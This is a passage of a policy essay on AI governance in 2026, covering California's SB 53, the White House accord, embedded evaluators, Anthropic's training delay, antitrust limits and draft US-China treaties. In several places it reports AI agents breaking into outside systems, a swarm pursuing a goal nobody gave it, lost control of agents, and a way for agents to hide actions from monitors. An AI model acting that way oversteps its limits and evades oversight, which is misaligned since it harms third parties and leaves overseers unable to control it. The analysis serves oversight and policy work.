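| Hugging Face attack | No AI rule that clearly covered it | July 2026 | July 2026, by Hugging Face | OpenAI proposed an amendment in August 2026; the state sued in November |

### A framework that is easier to keep

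SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but sets almost no minimum for what the company must promise in it. Suppose one company promises that outsiders will test every model for two weeks before release, and another promises to "consider" outside testing where appropriate. If each releases a model after one week of outside testing, only the first has broken the law, so its lawyers will advise it to make its promises vaguer, like the second company's.

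Anthropic's choice of document fits this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. As a result, Anthropic was legally bound only by vague commitments, not by its detailed ones. Gallagher is a critic, and a company could reasonably want to keep experimental promises out of court. Even so, this choice reduces the depth of the rule, as the vague codes of Responsible Care did.

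A company can also weaken its framework later. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. Read literally, this might allow a company to relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later, though a court might not accept that the revised framework applies before it is published. Journalists and employees can criticise the justification, but the law doesn't require it to be a good one.

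The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 may not solve this. Gallagher points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find it compliant, because the framework is easy to satisfy. She prefers the arrangement in financial accounting, where an expert body writes the standards under a government regulator's supervision and companies can't choose their own. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has defended the looser approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for officials to know the best standards.

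### Who is protected for speaking up

Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a company is ignoring its framework. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

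California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people eligible. An engineer who overhears that a colleague has altered a test result might not qualify. At UCSF in 1977, the safety committee first heard of the forbidden plasmid through a laboratory technician, who would probably not have qualified under a similar definition.

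Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, so "illusion" may be too strong. But that law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and many dangerous decisions at an AI company are legal. Neither the new protection nor the anonymous channel covers an employee who goes to the press, which is how NIH's recombinant DNA office learned of the UCSF breach.

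### Evidence for later rules

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to learn enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the dilemma the law is meant to ease. Governments may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence about how well these work, while public bodies build the ability to check that evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

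Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which adds a little to the state's expertise. The report doesn't treat SB 53 as sufficient and calls for better assessment of models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. It also argues that California's early choices about how to apply the law will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

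The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports the argument for transparency because outsiders could compare OpenAI's framework with its safety report line by line. But OpenAI had published such documents before the law required them. The state apparently learned of the 80 or more losses of control through an investigation that followed a public scandal, not through routine reports.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He expected compulsory audits to return under the next governor. The Office of Emergency Services' first anonymised summary of critical safety incidents is due from 1 January 2027. Under the current definition of such incidents, the summary could omit most of the occasions when OpenAI lost control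 of its agents.

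## The White House accord and the pledges to slow down, autumn 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, leaders of several rival AI companies said they wanted to slow down. By the end of September, six companies had signed safety promises at the White House. No law required any of this, and each company could still decide how much to do.

### From the summer's incidents to the accord

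Anthropic's models had also got into other organisations' systems. The company disclosed three such incidents in July and a fourth in September. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

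Anthropic found the first three incidents by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some. Anthropic found these in August while collecting transcripts to show METR, and discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outside system in January. A scan of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had taken seven months to notice the break-in, and might have taken longer if METR had not been waiting for the records.

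In July, AI company employees asked in an open letter for tools to slow development. They explained that nobody was slowing down already because each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

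On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been greatly speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in the Hugging Face attack, a swarm of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

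He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work within it, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training.

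Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman added that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The executives risked little by agreeing with Amodei, because his limits on progress would bind nobody until the others accepted them.

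The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names others who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are the most important non-signatories, since both had published safety frameworks for their advanced models in 2025.

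### Four layers of control

The companies that signed the accord agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
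3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

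The accord sets no deadline for any of the four layers, names no auditor, and doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. It sets no penalty for ignoring those findings and gives neither the auditor nor the government power to stop a release. An auditor who discovered that a company's monitoring had failed would report to the company's board. INPO's inspectors also reported privately to the companies they inspected, but an insurer and a regulator backed them.

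The rule has been in force since 29 September 2026. Nobody has established a serious breach, so there are no dates of discovery or repair to report. A breach would also be hard to identify. For example, a company that still has no auditor in 2028 could say that it is looking for a suitable one.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. It usually treats a claim as deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If a company advertised that independent auditors checked its models when none did, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary case.

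A broken promise under the accord would be harder to prosecute. The companies made their promises to the president, in general terms, and a statement of intentions isn't false just because the company later changes its mind. The FTC would have to show that the company had repeated the promise to customers, that the promise mattered to them, and that the company had either never meant to keep it or kept implying that it was honoring it after it had stopped. Such a case is possible, since banks and hospitals that buy AI services might well care about outside audits.

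A successful case would probably end in an order rather than a fine. The FTC generally can't impose civil penalties for a first deception of this kind, but it can forbid the company to repeat it and often requires outside assessments for many years. The company could then face large penalties for breaking the order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy claims, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. An FTC order could therefore turn a voluntary promise into a binding one, but only after the company had broken it once, which may be too late if the company is near a decisive capability.

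The FTC would also have to be willing to bring a case. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. States have similar laws against unfair business practices, and California is already using its own against OpenAI.

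### Letting outsiders in

*Embedded evaluators* are outside reviewers who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it.

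Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have admitted evaluators in this way, and they did so on rather different terms. CNA describes the two arrangements in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One researcher from each, with an escort and OpenAI's own devices; internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact without the evaluators disclosing it |
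| METR at Anthropic, announced on 15 October | Six people with company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No company veto over findings; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Only with Anthropic's approval |

Anthropic also plans an intermediate level of access, at which evaluators would see less than METR does but could publish without approval. It is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Even METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

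Google and Meta had given METR some access earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The accord doesn't require Google or Meta to go further, since an external auditor can do the job it describes without working on site.

Days before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that trade secrets would leak. That fear is reasonable because the same fact about a training method may reveal both how dangerous a model is and how to build one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals who knew more about one another's progress often took greater risks. But a company can use secrecy to hide an embarrassing finding, so METR's right to object publicly to a redaction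 is valuable.

### What the evaluators found

The evaluators who visited OpenAI found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, including a way for agents to keep some of their actions from being checked. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but the public got only an outline of it.

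METR's first detailed criticism of Anthropic's August Risk Report was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, without relying on embedded access, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes.

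Anthropic had concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own was low in July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

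A reader of the public report would therefore have reached about the right conclusion, but partly for the wrong reasons. The reasons matter because a safety case based on limited capability stops being valid as models improve.

METR had much better access for its November study of Anthropic's research speed, including interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of internal data. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR found Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, though it cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-defined tasks. METR measured this acceleration while Anthropic's chief executive was urging the industry to slow down.

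Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

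METR does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models, and its reviews of Anthropic don't read as if the company controlled them. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because the evaluators make detection more likely but add no penalty. In ordinary times, the embarrassment of throwing METR out deters Anthropic from doing so, but a company close to a decisive capability might accept the embarrassment.

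### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, is the first and usually most expensive stage of building it. The delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to give Anthropic time to improve how it protects the model weights and how it makes the model behave as intended. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing.

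Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. He wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. The difference gives some idea of how much longer a company will wait if its rivals have to do the same.

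Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic had also already disclosed, in a share-sale filing on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and had listed among the risks to investors that it might fall behind competitors. Its commercial releases arrived on schedule in September and November. The article concedes that lying in such a filing is legally risky, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates if their access extends to training plans.

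The delay may have had little effect on the pace of AI. Work that continues during the wait can make up much of the lost time, and rivals don't have to wait. In his September essay, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Even if each six-week delay held AI back in full, it would take almost nine of them to gain one year.

The benefit also depends on what Anthropic achieves in those six weeks. If it makes its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. Anthropic has also given up more than this before. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's account of how the company kept its Mythos models from general release from February to June 2026 while it built stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this probably used up much of a several-month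 lead. Neither delay was compulsory, because version 3.0 of the company's safety policy had removed its general duty to pause.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI supports pacing too. This support does not reduce Anthropic's disadvantage unless OpenAI also postpones a training run or a release.

### The antitrust obstacle

The obvious solution is for the companies to agree to wait, but that might be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts usually don't consider the benefits of an agreement to limit output before condemning it. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

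A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had chosen competition and the engineers could not overrule that choice. If AI companies agreed to postpone their next models by six months, a customer or a smaller rival could sue and cite that case.

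Signing a document in front of the president does not exempt companies from antitrust law. They face less legal risk when they develop common tests or share information about security flaws, as the accord envisages, than when they agree to slow down together. Each company can also slow down by itself, and they can lobby together for a law that slows them all. Antitrust law therefore allows a company to delay alone, the sacrifice that helps its rivals most, but discourages a joint delay that would leave the companies' relative positions unchanged.

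### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes how a pledge can become law. Companies try out a practice, the workable parts become standard across the industry, and legislators require them of everyone. Airlines adopted many safety practices voluntarily before American regulators made them compulsory. Trying a rule first also reveals its mistakes before it becomes law.

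A practice can acquire legal force without a statute. When someone sues a company for negligence, courts often ask what careful companies in the same business do. If most frontier developers hired outside auditors, one that didn't would find it harder to claim that it had taken reasonable care. This could eventually put pressure on Microsoft and Amazon, even though they did not sign the accord.

Wildeford also gives reasons for doubt. Companies can abandon a pledge once public attention moves on, and a pledge may give politicians an excuse to do nothing. Aviation also had decades to turn its customs into rules, whereas AI can change greatly in two or three years. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. As calls for regulation grew,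 the White House then chose corporate self-policing.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. The discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, by contrast, covered why pledges would not survive without legislation and whether anyone can measure the frontier that companies are supposed to pace.

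So far the companies' pledges have not stopped them from asking for laws, but the laws they propose could weaken existing ones. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's June blueprint for turning recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan later introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal version of the California and New York laws with an added power to order emergency shutdowns. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, warns that the act would permanently override the states and leave enforcement to one federal official, so nobody else could act if that official did nothing.

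Anthropic's position has shifted. A draft bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his November essay, Amodei instead wrote that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. He proposed five legal requirements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace frontier development. The first three resemble what Anthropic already does, which supports the idea that practice can lead to law. The last two would restrict Anthropic's rivals as much as Anthropic itself, which no pledge has done.

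The accord would do the most harm if Congress used it to justify overriding state laws without replacing them, and less if the states kept their powers while companies gained experience with auditors. Congress has not yet decided which course to take. The president's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the beginning of February 2027, a few weeks after Anthropic's postponed training run could begin.

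## Proposed treaties to limit AI development

A law that slowed every American AI company would still leave Chinese companies free to continue. Several groups have therefore drafted treaties that would bind both countries. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the full text of one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task. No government has adopted the draft.

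### What the draft would ban

The MIRI team's draft treaty limits the number of computing operations used to train a model. The team would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
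| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The proposed ban on training is strict, starting at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 covers a model. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a much better one.

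The draft also bans or controls research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because these would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the limits. It exempts work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

### Registering and watching the chips

Training runs are hard to detect from outside a building, but inspectors can count chips. The draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's figures, they would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small cluster could hardly break the ban.

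Each country would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. It would then update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Inspectors would check how the chips were being used by watching them on camera, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared computations. If they couldn't establish what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

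Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because only a few companies make the essential parts, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

### States that stay outside or leave

Like the Montreal Protocol, the draft puts countries that stay out at a disadvantage. Members could buy chips and use one another's data centres under supervision, while non-members would normally be unable to buy chips or the equipment to make them. MIRI also suggests banning imports of non-members' AI services, and expects their existing chips to wear out or become obsolete.

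MIRI concedes that countries outside the treaty could still recruit researchers from member countries or find ways to train models with fewer chips. One might also rush to build superintelligence, and members that doubted they could stop it might abandon the treaty and join the race.

A member of the draft treaty could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A state that left in order to race would have little reason to give them up. As a last resort, the draft therefore lets members sabotage or bomb a project heading for superintelligence, whether or not its host belongs to the treaty. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. I doubt a nuclear power would keep that promise after missiles had hit one of its data centres.

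The power to strike matters because the treaty's institutions could easily deadlock. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which approves short-notice inspections and rules on violations, and acts only by consensus. Read literally, the consensus rule would let either country block an inspection of its own sites, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed a Security Council response to a complaint about its biological weapons.

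### What must work on the first day

The training ban would apply at once, but the chip register would not be due for 120 days. At the speed the draft assumes, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours, and about a thousand times that many before the register was due. The largest data centres would therefore need to have inspectors inside from the start or be switched off.

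Each government would also need to know fairly well where the other's chips were, since a register lists only the chips that owners declare. Intelligence agencies probably know the largest sites already. Smaller stocks are harder to trace. According to the draft, smugglers had brought an estimated 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China by late 2025.

Inspectors would have to be on site until remote monitoring becomes reliable. The draft cites an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report on their own use even when a government tries to tamper with them.

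MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that it does not expect governments to adopt all of this in one step. The draft sketches six stages:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, start tracking chips and fund research on verification.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information on powerful systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance.
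3. They negotiate limits and test ways of monitoring chips.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. They put the solutions into practice.

The third stage would let inspectors make their first mistakes before the ban depended on their work. Nuclear inspectors had no such practice at finding undeclared sites, and governments gave them stronger powers only after they had missed such sites in Iraq.

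### When defection would pay

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask whether two rival powers would keep an agreement to limit AI development. In their model, a state that secretly defects improves its chance of reaching a dominant position first. Once the other side notices, it races too, and both run a risk of catastrophe that the agreement would have avoided.

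They set the value of a working agreement at 1. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement holds if

W(1 − d)q < 1

where W is the value of winning, d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. Defecting then pays only if the defector has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If the other side reacts so quickly that the race is even, defecting is worth about 0.68 and both keep the agreement.

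The result is sensitive to how much a state wants to win. If winning is worth 2, a 56 percent chance is enough to justify defecting. But if d is above 1 − 1/W, or one in three when W is 1.5, even certain victory would not justify a race. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/W, which does not follow from its own condition.)

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather lose to a rival than die in a catastrophe, which makes defection more attractive. For example, suppose that complying is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If defecting carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and otherwise a 70 percent chance of winning, it is worth 0.95 and the agreement holds. If losing is worth 0.3, defecting is worth 1.03 and the agreement fails.

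### Inspecting the chips or building in the rules

Aarne and Petrie discuss a proposed secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that could support two kinds of agreement. In one, the processor only provides evidence of what the chip has been doing, and governments respond to violations themselves. In the other, the chip will not run forbidden work, and changing its rules requires signatures from most or all of the participating states.

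Rules built into chips would keep a government from simply starting a banned training run, but they could also slow its response if a rival state secretly found a way around them. The government might need months to remove the restrictions from its own chips or build new ones. Under an agreement that relies on verification alone, it could start racing the same day.

In the model, this difference affects q, the defector's chance of winning. Suppose q is 55 percent under verification alone and 80 percent if the defector has defeated the built-in rules. With W at 1.5 and d at 10 percent, defecting is worth 0.74 in the first case and 1.08 in the second. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable, if it works. Its weakness is that one breach could set off a sudden race in which both sides use unrestricted chips.

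Their preference depends on the other side having time to respond to a defection. If a defector could gain a decisive advantage within hours, the other side's freedom to race would be useless, and built-in rules would be better. In 2025 they considered such a rapid advantage implausible.

### Detection against breakout

Breakout time is how long a party needs to get from its first violation to the forbidden capability. Detection and response together must take less time than that. Suppose breakout takes 12 months, inspectors need three months to find the violation, and governments need two more to stop it. They finish with seven months to spare. If better methods cut breakout to four months, the same five-month process finishes a month too late.

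The draft accepts a fairly short breakout time because it lets countries keep their chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough capacity, but they decided against this because it would also take away useful AI services. The draft tries to save time in other ways, by giving a member accused of a violation five days to respond and by letting the council cap chip production to prevent stockpiling.

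AI that does AI research could shorten breakout time further. In August 2025 the MIRI team thought that running existing models could not contribute much to developing superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Anthropic has since reported meeting its threshold for automated AI research, so under a treaty signed now, inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models were working on. The draft warns that this monitoring could become much more expensive, or even impossible, if capabilities kept advancing before a treaty began.

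### The enforcement breaking point

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review eight sets of proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. They divide the task into three parts: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. They expect the first two to remain manageable for some years, because inspectors can cut the power to a monitored facility and few factories can make the chips.

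Finding hidden chips is harder, even more so as violations require less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten define the *enforcement breaking point* as the threshold at which a policy stops working. Below it, too many people can break the rule with equipment that is too small to find.

Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with roughly 10,000 H100s if nobody has tried to hide it, but smaller ones increasingly resemble ordinary commercial buildings. If the owner is actively hiding the facility, one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected. The estimate for unhidden facilities rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

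Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, or about two weeks on 80,000 H100s, and the computing it requires halves every year. The ban's threshold stays at 10^24 operations.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a two-week run | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 80,000 | Banned and easy to find |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 10,000 | Banned, at the limit of detection |
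| 6 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1,250 | Banned but hard to find |
| 7 | 7.8 × 10^23 | 625 | No longer banned |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^22 | 78 | No longer banned |

The ban becomes difficult to enforce after about three years, four years before the computing needed for the capability falls below the legal limit. Lowering the limit in year seven would make the training illegal again but no easier to detect. The computing needed may also fall faster than by half each year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level each year, which would put it below the limit in the fifth year.

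This is the best argument for the ban on research, which is also the most intrusive measure in the draft. To enforce the ban, governments would have to keep track of perhaps tens of thousands of researchers through interviews, informants and intelligence. They would also find it harder to withdraw a published idea than to recall a chip.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only when the treaty began. The inspectors would thus face their hardest task when they had the least experience.

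### Does shared danger change the incentives?

Someone can think a treaty desirable and still doubt that it would work. The MIRI draft itself calls research on AI verification "nascent". Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what would happen after they found a violation. The second omission is serious because INPO's inspectors found the problems at Peach Bottom more than two years before anyone acted effectively.

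The leading state has the most to gain from staying out. In Aarne and Petrie's model, if it has an 80 percent chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it will join on equal terms only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. If it values victory at 2, the threshold rises to 37.5 percent. The weaker state could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive, but that would mean accepting its rival's lead.

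Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leader overestimates what it would win. They doubt that a slight lead would let a country dominate the others, since rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres. They therefore cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. They also cut the score for racing together from 2 to 1 because of the shared danger. Mutual restraint still scores 3, and holding back alone scores 0.

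These changes are not enough to make restraint attractive. A country now does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. The next step changes this by raising the score for mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation could make AI safer and war less likely. With these scores, each country prefers to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will do the same.

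Their argument shows that leaders can agree to a treaty without sacrificing their country's interests. But the score of 5 depends on cooperation bringing the promised benefits, which the sceptic disputes. Leaders also have to believe in the danger. President Trump, who has rejected a slowdown, probably puts the risk of catastrophe well below 17 percent. Better evidence of danger might therefore help a treaty as much as better inspectors would, because a government that fears the race needs less deterrence.

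### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council confirming both in nearly the same words. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control. Before the summit, Trump had said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

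The US-China communication channel for AI incidents had no starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that the US and Chinese governments each need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, and must then agree on when to notify each other. The American rules have gaps, since California's reporting law seems not to have covered the Hugging Face attack. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that the September results might be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

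Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account repeated that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this promise.

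The incident channel belongs to the second of the draft's six stages, but the two countries have not completed the first. None of these announcements mentions a limit on training, a register of chips or a right to inspect. No treaty rule is in force yet, so there are no dates of breach, discovery or repair to record.
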